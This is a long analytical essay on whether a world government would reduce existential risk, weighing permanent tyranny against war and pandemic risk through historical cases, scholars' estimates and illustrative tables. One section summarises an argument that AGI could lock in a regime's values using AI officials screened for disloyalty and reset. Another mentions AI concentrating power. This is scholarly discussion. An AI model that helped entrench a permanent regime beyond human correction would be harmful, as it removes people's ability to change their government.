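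Nobody knows the real rate at which an institution's effects are cancelled, and this uncertainty raises the share we should expect to last. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent each year. After a thousand years, 0.005 per cent of the effect would remain in the first case and 90 per cent in the second, so the expected share is about 45 per cent. Using the average rate of about 0.5 per cent would instead give less than 1 per cent. Nearly all the expected long-run value comes from the possibility that the institution's effects are very hard to cancel. Technology that made institutions permanent would make this more likely, for bad institutions as well as good ones.

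An institution's long-run value depends on the rate at which its effects end, which may be much lower than the rate at which institutions close. A court that protects people only while it operates stops doing good when it closes, but if an inspectorate prevented humanity's extinction in its first ten years and closed in the eleventh, people would go on benefiting for as long as humanity survived.

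## Would a world government make a lasting catastrophe less likely?

A world government might prevent a nuclear war but become a permanent tyranny. In *Singleton*, Stuart Armstrong asks how to weigh these dangers. He thinks a single authority, or at least much better coordination between states, would reduce most of the largest risks. The threat of nuclear war would fade, and the world could fight a pandemic with one strategy instead of uncoordinated national ones. But he also counts a stable world tyranny with mass surveillance as an existential catastrophe, so whether to support a world government depends on how likely such a tyranny is.

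To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the risk of existential catastrophe is 20 per cent without a world government. With one, the risk from war, pandemics and so on falls to 10 per cent, but the chance of permanent tyranny rises by 5 percentage points.

| Arrangement | Other risks | Added risk of permanent tyranny | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate states, as now | 20% | 0 | 20% |
| World government | 10% | 5% | 15% |
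| World government, more prone to tyranny | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Separate states with better treaties | 15% | 0 | 15% |

In the table, the risk is five percentage points lower under a world government than under the present arrangement. That advantage would disappear if tyranny added ten points, or if weaker coordination alone could reduce the risk to 15 per cent. The third column counts only the extra risk of tyranny, because the 20 per cent already includes the possibility that one country conquers the others and rules them forever.

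Armstrong would call a world government acceptable if it were at least as good as any developed democracy of today. He chose a modest standard so that people with different ideals could still agree on the comparison. He also warns against getting lost in arguments about design. Suppose a world government would cut other risks by 10 points but add a risk of tyranny, and a rule requiring it to publish its records would lower that added risk from 7 points to 3. The government would be worth having with or without the rule. If the rule instead lowered the added risk from 12 points to 8, the government would be worth having only with the rule. He is right that most improvements won't settle whether to have a world government, although anyone drafting its constitution would want the four-point reduction in either case.

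### Why past totalitarian regimes ended

Caplan's "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), is the best-known attempt to estimate the risk of tyranny. Totalitarian governments try to remake how people think and behave, whereas ordinary dictatorships mostly want to stay in power. Caplan says the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last long, and asks whether that was luck.

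Caplan thinks it largely was. Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, so a more cautious Hitler could probably have ruled for life. Stalin and Mao did rule for life, and their systems softened only under their successors. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping largely returned farming to private hands. Economic failure doesn't explain these changes, because communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people. Caplan thinks the new leaders were unwilling to keep accepting the harm their systems caused.

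He thinks the most important reason was that they could see how other people lived. Senior officials were the most likely to travel, and they found that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can prevent such doubts by closing its borders, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas, and it falls further behind until its neighbours can remove it at little risk to themselves.

Officials in a totalitarian world government would have no better country to compare it with, and it could stagnate without falling behind a rival. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would be nearly as stable. The main danger to those states would be a province that broke away, became freer and made the rest look bad.

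Caplan admits there are few cases to learn from, and he counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one. North Korea doesn't fit his account well, because the Kim family has kept its system through two successions even though neighbouring South Korea is one of the world's richer democracies. Free neighbours may therefore be a weaker check than he supposes. Tokugawa Japan, which Armstrong suggests studying as an example of an isolated society, fits better. Its rulers shut out most foreigners in the 1630s and stayed in power until 1868, fifteen years after American warships arrived to demand that they open the country. But they weren't totalitarian, and by then they also had many problems at home.

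### Caplan's estimates

New technology could solve the problem of succession even without a world government. Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make much difference, since the later Soviet leaders kept the country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Secret doubters inside the party are more dangerous to a regime. Brain scans or genetic tests might identify them before they were promoted, and drugs might make them docile. Treatments that stopped ageing would avoid succession altogether, and he thinks Stalin and Mao might still be in power if they had had them.

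Caplan then estimates the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more.

| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |
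| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

These figures are one economist's judgement, informed by the history above, and he calls them guesswork. They are at least consistent with each other. If the chance of a single world state were 20 per cent, that possibility alone would account for the whole 5 per cent (a quarter of 20 per cent), so Caplan must think the chance is no higher than that.

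The gap between 0.1 and 25 per cent isn't necessarily the effect of a world government. Countries might unite because of a terrible war or a radical ideology, and either could make tyranny more likely whether or not they united. But Caplan expects any world government to begin democratically, so for him the 25 per cent is mainly the chance that a world democracy decays.

Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than a world of separate states does, because a single country might otherwise use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subdue all the others. Caplan replied that modern communications would stop any country from keeping such a breakthrough to itself for long enough to do this. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and did not conquer the world, which gives his argument some support.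 But a country whose AI systems could speed up its own research might gain far more in four years than the United States did. In that case, the 0.1 per cent estimate for a world of separate states is much too low.

In a post on Econlib, Caplan wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over his own scenario. He also found most of the book's other catastrophes unconvincing, and said only nuclear war gave him pause. So he would dispute both the 20 per cent in the first row of the example and the 5 per cent for tyranny.

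### Could AI keep a regime's values fixed?

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI able to do everything people do could let an institution pursue the same goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Unlike Caplan's regime, such an institution would not need human officials who might lose faith.

The argument starts from the fact that computers can store information almost perfectly. Suppose a regime keeps its founding document on three machines, each with a 1 per cent chance of corrupting its copy in any year, and restores all of them each year to the majority version. The chance of losing the original in a given year is then about 0.03 per cent. With five machines it is about 0.001 per cent, and adding more copies can make it as small as desired.

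No document can cover every situation, so the regime would also store minds that understood what its founders wanted, either AI systems or detailed simulations of the founders' brains. Officials facing a new question could run a fresh copy of such a mind and ask it. The officials would be AI systems too, and the regime could test them for disloyalty and reset any that had changed. It could spread copies across distant places so that no natural disaster would destroy them all.

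The regime would still have to defend itself against outsiders. Finnveden and his co-authors therefore assume that it starts out dominant, for instance because most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up. They describe what would be feasible without claiming that anyone is likely to do it. People could use the same methods to preserve a good constitution.

Their argument also assumes that people can build AI systems whose goals reliably match what their makers intended. They acknowledge that humans seem to store their values as a tangle of habits and intuitions, which new experiences can change. If AI systems store values in a similar way, those values might drift too. Resetting an AI official to its first day would help, but it would also erase everything the official had learned since. Having several copies check one another works well against random faults but badly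 against a flaw they all share, because every copy would make the same mistake and fail to notice it.

Preserving a text also doesn't settle what it means. The clause of the US Constitution that lets Congress regulate trade between the states has not changed since 1788, but in 1942 the Supreme Court held that it let Congress limit how much wheat a farmer grew to feed his own animals. Stored minds are meant to prevent this kind of reinterpretation, but a mind from 2040 may have no settled opinion if it is asked in the year 9000 about a kind of being that didn't exist in its time.

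Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* concedes that the blog author's earlier case for lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no detailed technical report behind it. Finnveden and his co-authors have since supplied much of the missing detail, but nobody can test a claim about a million years of stability. Their strongest point is that political change usually has human causes, such as death, doubt and disloyal soldiers, which might not exist in a government run by machines.

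It's also unclear whether the future would still be fixed if several such institutions had conflicting values, a question raised by a reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*. Competition between them might lead to the evolutionary future that Assadi fears. The essay estimates a more than one-in-three chance that AI will start to improve explosively within ten years, and predicts that many ways of making institutions permanent would follow in quick succession. If so, states might have to decide about world government before they know how to keep one from becoming permanent.

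AI could also weaken democracy without making the change permanent. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores an unlikely but serious outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Governments have often had to bargain with their subjects for taxes and soldiers. A ruler who could get revenue and military force from machines would have less reason to bargain.

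### How well have constitutional limits held?

Designers of world governments mostly rely on constitutions to prevent tyranny. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions since 1789 and put their typical life expectancy at 19 years. Many countries replaced a bad constitution with a better one, but the short lifespan is still a reason to be cautious about a constitution meant to last for thousands of years.

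Germany shows how federal limits can fail. In July 1932, before Hitler took office, the central government used emergency powers to take over Prussia, which had about three-fifths of the country's people. The following March, parliament voted by more than the required two-thirds to let Hitler's government make laws without it, while the Nazis kept the Communist members away and stormtroopers filled the building. A two-thirds rule gives little protection once one side can decide who votes. In January 1934 the government abolished the state parliaments. Germany regained its federal system after 1945 because it lost the war and the Western Allies insisted on one, but a world state would have no outside powers to restore its federal system.

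In India, limits on government power weakened and then recovered. Indira Gandhi's government declared an emergency in 1975 and jailed its opponents. The Supreme Court ruled that prisoners could not challenge their detention while the emergency lasted. In 1977 Gandhi called an election, lost and left office, and her successors made emergencies harder to declare. The constitution helped, but it might not have been enough if she had never called the election.

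Leaders often escape limits on their power by legal means. A worldwide study by Mila Versteeg and colleagues, *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), found that about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their permitted terms after 2000 tried to stay longer. Almost all who tried used a legal route, such as an amendment or a friendly court. The party that won Hungary's 2010 election got two-thirds of the seats with about 53 per cent of the vote. The next year it wrote a new constitution without opposition support. The Chicago draft's amendment rule would be harder to satisfy than Hungary's, as long as the high court stayed independent of the president.

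In *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg found that writing an individual right such as free speech into a constitution made little difference to how governments behaved. Rights that people exercise through organisations, such as unions, parties and churches, had more effect, apparently because the organisations can fight back. A world constitution might therefore do more to restrain a world government by leaving states their own police, courts and taxes than by listing what that government must never do. But states with these powers could also hide a forbidden laboratory more easily.

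Strong states can oppress people too. The US Constitution has forbidden racial discrimination in voting since 1870, yet Southern states kept most of their Black citizens from voting until the federal government enforced the rule in 1965. In that case, limits on the central government helped the states continue the oppression.

The risk may fall over time. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in *Modernization* (1997) that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy collapsed in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975. Armstrong's impression from history, which he calls very informal, is that regimes are most likely to get worse just after a violent or dramatic change, and that severe decline becomes unlikely after the first few generations of leaders. If he is right, Somin's constant risk of 1 per cent a year is too high for an old world government, but may be about right, or too low,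 for a new one.

All this evidence is about whether governments become tyrannies, but the comparison also depends on whether a tyranny would ever end. The 5 per cent in the example is a 50 per cent chance of tyranny multiplied by a 10 per cent chance that it would then be permanent. Past tyrannies have all eventually changed or fallen, which suggests that the chance of permanence has been low. If AI raised that chance to 40 per cent, the added risk would be 20 per cent, and the total risk under a world government would be 30 per cent, compared with 20 per cent without one. But if AI systems could reliably enforce a good constitution, the chance of a tyranny arising would fall.

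### Would the other risks fall?

Maxwell Tabarrok thinks a world government would raise the total risk of existential catastrophe. He was responding to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, so he mainly has a worldwide surveillance state in mind. He argues that such a state, whatever its purpose, would first have to stay in power. It would crush dissent, look for scapegoats and hold back any technology that might create rivals, because a society that never changes is easier to control. Religious, ethnic and business groups would all try to capture it, and a group that succeeded could impose enormous burdens on everyone else.

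He also objects that a government with the power to solve a problem may not solve it. Governments could end their own wasteful farm subsidies without other countries' agreement, but almost every country has them because farmers are better organised than taxpayers. One of Armstrong's readers also raised Waltz's worry about civil war. The Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China killed perhaps 20 million people, more than most wars between countries.

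Tabarrok's claim that a world government would seek out dangerous technologies is the least convincing part of his case. Countries now build most of their weapons because they fear one another. A government with no foreign enemies would have much less reason to keep thousands of warheads, or to rush an unsafe AI system into use before a rival did. It would still want AI for surveillance, and it might keep nuclear weapons to deter rebels. The bigger worry is what it would do if a region rebelled.

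Tabarrok would rather let technology advance quickly and widely, since he expects most dangerous inventions to have an antidote. Suppose ten inventions, including a deadly virus and its vaccine, arrive one at a time in random order. The virus comes first half the time. If the inventions arrive in pairs, the virus and vaccine sometimes arrive together, and the chance that the virus comes first falls to 44 per cent. A reader replied that a vaccine protects nobody until people have made and distributed it, while one release is enough for the virus.

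He accepts that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons, and that more moderate global governance could bring some easy reductions in risk. His argument is therefore strong against a government that watches everybody, but much weaker against one with a few narrow powers. In the example, he would keep "other risks" near 20 per cent, or raise them, for a government that watches everybody.

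The two kinds of risk also affect each other. Caplan points out that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, which makes disasters harder to foresee. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. An otherwise temporary tyranny might therefore end in extinction because nobody dared to tell the leader about a laboratory leak. But such states can deal with a danger effectively once their leaders take it seriously, as when Stalin built nuclear weapons very quickly.

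### Judging a particular world government

A loose democratic federation and a police state would have very different figures, but the example treats "a world government" as one thing. Juan Gil suggests judging any body that acts on a global scale by five traits. Benevolence is how well its values fit with improving the long-term future. Competence is how well it makes plans, and power is what it can use to carry them out. Stability is how likely its values and abilities are to last, and scope is how much of civilisation it controls.

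The effect of each trait depends on the others. More power is good in a government that is benevolent and competent, but may be harmful in any other. Stability likewise makes a good government better and a bad one worse. A right to leave the federation, for example, lowers stability. It lets regions escape a bad world government, but it could also let a region with a dangerous laboratory leave a good one. Nobody can be sure at the founding how good the government will be, so it makes sense to limit its power until it has shown how it behaves.

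The size of the future explains why opponents of a world government care so much about keeping some territory outside it. Gil compares a future controlled entirely by a government with worthless goals to one in which a decent government holds 5 per cent and a government with worthless goals holds the rest. The second is vastly better, since 5 per cent of an enormous future is still enormous. But this assumes that the small territory can survive beside a much larger and hostile neighbour.

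The framework includes no way to measure any of these traits, and Gil warns that a government is not really one agent with one set of values. The framework is most useful for checking arguments that cover only some of the traits. For example, supporters of world government often describe its power and assume it would be benevolent, while Caplan's chapter is mostly about stability.

### Over a longer period

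Caplan's 25 per cent is too high for the original example, since it would give the world government a total risk of 35 per cent. But his figure covers a tyranny that could begin at any time in a thousand years, while people usually estimate other existential risks for a single century, as Ord does.

The next table compares the two on the same basis. It assumes that a world government halves the other risks in every century and has a 25 per cent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny within the thousand years. It leaves out Caplan's 0.1 per cent chance of such a tyranny if states remain separate.

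| Other risks per century without a world government | Chance of a thousand years without catastrophe: separate states | The same chance: world government |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 26% |
| 5% | 60% | 58% |
| 2% | 82% | 68% |

Even with Caplan's pessimistic figure for tyranny, a world government makes a lasting catastrophe less likely if other risks stay at 20 per cent a century. It makes no difference if those risks are about 5.5 per cent. Someone who agrees with Huemer that technology will keep making destruction easier should expect the level of risk in the first row or worse. Caplan, who fears little besides nuclear war, would probably choose the last row. Much of their disagreement about world government is therefore about how dangerous the world is without one.

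Treaties could still do better than either. If other risks are 20 per cent a century with separate states, treaties would have to bring them below about 12.5 per cent, and keep them there, to beat the world government in the first row. The record of treaties gives little reason to expect that at present, especially for dangers that inspectors can't detect. But states can leave or rewrite a failed treaty, while a failed world government might not let anyone replace it. That favours trying treaties first, unless the danger is too close to leave time for a second attempt.

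## Could a world government come about?

Even if a world government would make everyone safer, the idea is of little use if states could never form one or would have to fight a nuclear war to do so. No state has ever ruled the whole world, but political units have grown enormously over the past three thousand years, and at least one well-known scholar thinks a world state is inevitable.

### Fewer states, then more

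*Why a World State is Inevitable* (Wendt 2003) cites the anthropologist Robert Carneiro's estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC. Today it has about 200. Assadi sees a similar trend in the history of life, from single cells to animals and then to ant colonies and wolf packs.

Carneiro's figures imply that the number of communities halved about every 260 years. At that rate, it would take roughly another 2,000 years to get from 200 to one. Wendt guesses 100 to 200 years, though he says his argument does not depend on this guess.

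Since 1945 the number of states has gone up. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193, mostly because colonies became independent. Wendt thinks this supports his theory, because people whom empires had treated as inferiors now have their own states and can join something larger by consent. He may be right about what those people wanted. But if mergers and break-ups both support the theory, it is hard to see what number of states would count against it. Conquest also caused much of the earlier long decline, and since 1945 states have very rarely annexed the whole of another recognised state.

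### Wendt's five stages

Wendt helped found constructivism, the school of international relations that explains what states want by the ideas they share. His argument is teleological, meaning it explains a process by the end it tends towards. A puppy doesn't try to become a dog, but it will become one unless it dies first. Wendt thinks a world of separate states develops in a similar way.

Weapons create part of the pressure toward a world state, because states that fear one another compete to improve them and so make war more destructive. Wendt doesn't think this pressure is enough, because nuclear powers can deter each other. People who distrust one another may also fail to set up a common authority even if all of them would gain from it. He therefore looks for something that could change how people see outsiders.

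Wendt finds it in the struggle for recognition, an idea he takes from the philosopher Hegel. To recognise someone is to accept that she has a standing that limits what you may do to her. People want this badly enough to risk their lives for it. A master can force a slave to show him respect, but respect from someone he considers worthless doesn't satisfy him, and the slave will resist when he can. Wendt concludes that only equal recognition is stable in the long run. States don't provide it at present, since in a war they may kill foreigners just for belonging to an enemy country.

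| Stage | What states accept | Why Wendt thinks it can't last |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | No limits on what they do to each other | Conquered peoples rebel, and equal rivals wear each other out |
| Society of states | Each other's right to exist, but limited wars continue | Wars cost more, and citizens object to dying in them |
| World society | A duty to settle disputes peacefully | Nobody has to help a state that an aggressor attacks |
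| Collective security | A duty to defend one another | Any member can leave, rearm and stop recognising the others |
| World state | A common authority over force, which they can't leave | He thinks this one does last |

States may skip stages or fall back for a time. To see why they might move from peaceful relations to mutual defence, suppose states A and B have stopped preparing for war with each other, and state C then threatens B. If C wins, A will have a hostile neighbour instead of a friendly one, so A has a selfish reason to help B.

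The last step is the hardest because great powers can already protect themselves, while weak states would gain from having their rights enforced. Wendt answers that destructive weapons will spread to weaker actors, giving North Korea and al-Qaeda as examples, and that smaller states will combine into new great powers. He concludes that the strong will eventually be safer under a common law. But great powers can instead try to stop the weapons from spreading, as they have with some success under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or rely on deterrence for another century.

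Wendt's world state could be quite loose. It could leave culture, the economy and local politics to its members, use national armies under a common command, and do without a single leader. He thinks a completed European Union extended to the whole planet would qualify. It would still be a world government, because no member could refuse its decisions about force.

"Inevitable" also has to mean inevitable if humanity survives. The weapons that are supposed to drive states together could kill everyone first.

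### Could states choose otherwise?

Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, criticises Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable, partly for being inconsistent with his earlier work. Wendt became known for arguing that "anarchy is what states make of it", so that rivalry between states is not a fact of nature. Shannon thinks constructivists should hold that history can move forward or backward, and that a world state is possible but not inevitable. If the outcome is fixed, people's decisions no longer seem to matter much.

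Wendt had anticipated some of this in his 2003 article, where he argued that people choose the route to a world state and the speed, and are responsible for how much suffering there is on the way. In his reply, *Agency, Teleology and the World State* (2005), he added that thinking about the end-state makes people aware of how their everyday actions help or hinder it, and that whole societies can decide their own fate, as individuals can. But on his account people can still decide only when and how a world state forms, not whether it does.

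Shannon seems to have the stronger argument. Wendt gives reasons to expect trouble at every stage before the last, but trouble doesn't guarantee a remedy. States can have good reason to fix a problem and still rely on a stopgap for decades, and nuclear deterrence may be such a stopgap.

An essay for E-International Relations objects that teleology is a poor method for studying political institutions because of path dependence, which means that earlier choices make some later ones much harder. In 1945, for example, the founders of the United Nations gave five countries a veto over changes to its Charter. Any of the five can now block a reform that would turn the organisation into a government, even if every other country wants it.

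### A prediction that is easier to fulfil

In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, a working paper for the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, Jebari and Adler (2025) make the broader prediction that humanity, if it survives, will probably come under a "world system of governance". They argue that the risk of extinction will fall as a result. If Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk this century instead held for every century, the risk over a thousand years would be 84 per cent, and preventing a catastrophe now would probably not secure a very long future.

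By this they mean global institutions that greatly reduce the risk of war between states, settle disputes with an authority that states accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. A world state would count, but so would a voluntary union of sovereign states. They draw on three schools of thought:

- Some realists think nuclear weapons make separate states unable to protect their citizens. James Burnham predicted in 1947 that the result would be either a world empire or the destruction of civilisation, while Deudney prefers mutual restraints.
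- Among constructivists, they rely on Wendt.
- Liberals expect trade, international institutions and the spread of democracy to reinforce one another until war becomes almost impossible, as it has inside the European Union.

Predicting a world system of governance is very different from predicting a world government. Suppose someone gives a 10 per cent chance to a world state within two centuries, 15 per cent to a union like Deudney's, and 30 per cent to a looser union of democracies. She should give a 55 per cent chance to a world system of governance, but still think a world government is unlikely.

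Jebari and Adler need only one of the three accounts to be right. But the accounts differ on what moves states, so they can't simply support one another, and each has its own difficulties. Deudney thinks global restraints would be useful, but states won't necessarily adopt them. Jebari and Adler argue that the change should take centuries rather than millennia, citing a rise in trade from about 25 per cent of world output in 1972 to 63 per cent in 2022. But trade had already reached about 60 per cent by 2008, so the trend they extend into the future had nearly stopped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the hopes of the 1990s for democracy and global cooperation as short-lived.

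### Consent or conquest

Assadi considers how a world government might form. In the voluntary route, national elites hand power to global bodies, gradually or all at once. Faint signs of this appear when officials in very different countries adopt similar rules, for example on human cloning.

The push might also come from a movement that doesn't exist yet. Someone in the year 600 who wondered whether one state would ever control the whole Middle East and North Africa would probably have compared the chances of the Persian and Byzantine empires. Within about a century and a half, Muslim rulers governed most of the region. (They got there largely by war, and Assadi expects any real case to mix consent with force.)

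A single country might instead conquer the rest after growing much faster than they did. By Assadi's figures, the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15. A similar change could take the United States or China from about 15 per cent to, say, 95. If its economy grew by 5 per cent a year and everyone else's by 2, this would take about 160 years, which gives rivals plenty of time to copy it or form an alliance. If AI raised its growth to 30 per cent while the others stayed at 2, the same rise would take about 19 years. But several countries could speed up almost together, and then none would dominate. A country could also come to dominate, more slowly, if its rivals stagnated for a long time.

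Wealth might not be enough, because a poor country with nuclear weapons can still do terrible damage. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons threaten its neighbours. The balance between attack and defence also matters. If one country alone learned to block nuclear missiles, it could threaten the rest without fearing retaliation. Its defences would have to be extraordinarily good, because stopping 99 per cent of 1,500 warheads would let 15 through.

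Mearsheimer thinks oceans make it too difficult for any state to dominate the whole world. Jebari and Adler reply that long-range drones, satellites and cyberattacks have made distance less of an obstacle than it was for the British Empire. They are probably right about distance, but being able to reach a hostile continent isn't enough to occupy it.

### The Baruch Plan

Great powers probably came closest to giving up military power by consent in 1946, when the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal worked out the basic idea that spring. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the board's main scientific thinker. They doubted that inspection would be enough, because if countries ran their own uranium mines and plants, inspectors would always be guessing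 whether a legal plant had a secret purpose. They proposed that only an international authority be allowed to run them, which would make any national mine a violation in itself. The authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that if a government seized the ones on its territory, other countries would be alerted and would have plants too.

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, beginning with the mines, license and inspect the rest, and promote peaceful uses of atomic energy. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and give the authority its technical knowledge. Baruch added swift punishment for violators, and insisted that no country could use its Security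 Council veto to escape it.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect. Control could come afterwards, and the veto would stay.

The Soviet Union had a practical reason to keep the veto. Most Security Council members were friendly to the United States and, without the veto, could have lawfully voted to punish the Soviet Union. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Soviet leaders saw Western plans for world government as attempts to impose American capitalism. Acheson thought Baruch's language about punishment added nothing useful and made Soviet agreement less likely. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to fight it, whatever the voting rules were.

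The order of steps was a commitment problem. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and industry to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its roughly nine bombs with no way to check that the Soviet Union wasn't building any. The two sides could perhaps have moved in small steps, with one bomb scrapped for each region opened, but the steps would not have been equally reversible. American engineers would still have known how to build a bomb, whereas the Soviet Union couldn't have made the location of its mines secret again.

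At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report based on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered to accept periodic inspections, but not international ownership. It vetoed the majority's plan in the Security Council in 1948 and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Better terms might not have saved the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and spies had given his scientists details of the American design. The Americans tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll during the talks. Wendt hopes that memories of terrible wars will push states towards common institutions, but such memories weren't enough in 1946, a year after a war that had killed more than fifty million people. Agreement may be especially hard, though, when one side has the weapon and the other is racing to get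 it. A quarter of a century later, when the two countries had similar arsenals, they agreed on some limits, although these were far weaker than the ones Baruch had proposed.

### The cost of the transition

The Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed in 1713 that Europe's princes form a permanent federation, with a congress to settle their disputes and a joint army to use against anyone who disobeyed. Rousseau thought the plan entirely rational. He wrote in 1756 that if the federation existed for a single day, its members would see the benefits and keep it forever. But he didn't expect princes to give up their power willingly. He thought only a revolution could create the federation, and that the revolution might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent for ages.

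The strength of this objection depends on how long the benefits last. In the earlier example, a world government cuts the risk of existential catastrophe from 20 to 15 per cent. If an attempt to create one has an even chance of success, provided it doesn't cause a catastrophe itself, the average risk afterwards is 17.5 per cent. The attempt is then worth making only if it has less than about a 3 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

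The thousand-year comparison, with Caplan's 25 per cent chance of a lasting tyranny, can give a very different result. If separate states face a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe each century, trying to form a world government would improve the odds of avoiding one, even if the attempt had a 40 per cent chance of causing one. If they face a risk of only 2 per cent, the attempt isn't worth making at all.

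The 40 per cent figure is a poor basis for action for almost anyone, because it depends on invented numbers and assumes that states can't wait for a safer opportunity. The people estimating the danger of a war to unite the world might also be the ones who want to start it. Wendt himself warns that people who believe a world state is inevitable could use that belief to justify war against those who refuse to join. Rousseau's objection is much weaker against a slow transfer of power by consent, but states have shown the least willingness to take that route.

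### Stopping halfway

Many philosophers would like to avoid the choice between sovereign states and a world state. Thomas Pogge, for example, would divide final authority between several levels, with global bodies supreme on some subjects and states on others. Debra Satz thinks the choice between the two extremes is a false dilemma. The political theorist Luke Ulaş, in *Doing Things by Halves* (2016), doubts that such intermediate arrangements are a satisfactory end point.

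The difficulty is clearest with enforcement. Baruch's authority would have owned the world's uranium mines, but it would have needed its members' armies to take back a mine that a great power had seized. If it couldn't count on those armies, every government would have had to prepare for it to fail, perhaps by secretly stockpiling uranium. If it had its own army strong enough to retake the mine, it would have been close to a world government, with the dangers that people chose the halfway arrangement to avoid. William Scheuerman similarly criticizes some proposals for global bodies for reproducing the main features of a state while their supporters deny wanting one.

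Past attempts to unite states have had different results. The American states replaced their weak confederation with a stronger federal government after eight years. The League of Nations collapsed. The European Union has remained somewhere between an alliance and a state for decades, and the other members stayed when Britain left in 2020, so a halfway institution can last. But the European Union has not had to disarm a great power, and NATO and American protection have helped keep its members safe, so it is a weak test of whether a similar arrangement could protect the whole world.

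### What would count as movement in 2026?

A good test of movement towards a world government is whether a global body could make a powerful state do something it had refused to do. New meetings and advisory panels are poor evidence, since states can ignore them. The world would have moved towards one if inspectors could enter a laboratory or data centre over the host government's objection, if the permanent members of the Security Council gave up their veto on even one subject, or if a global body could collect its own taxes. A global body commanding national troops that their governments could not withdraw would be a much larger step.

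Nothing that states have agreed in 2026 passes this test. The talks on biological weapons still require consensus, and the American and Chinese governments can each ignore a warning sent through their new AI channel. There has been more movement away from cooperation. In January the United States left the World Health Organization and the Paris Agreement, and in February New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired. A world government by consent was already a long way off before these setbacks.

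Signs that a world government might come about through conquest rather than treaties would include one country's share of world output rising from 15 to 40 per cent within a decade, or a missile shield that worked against a large arsenal in realistic tests. Either would make conquest easier, even if no government had yet said that it wanted to rule the world.
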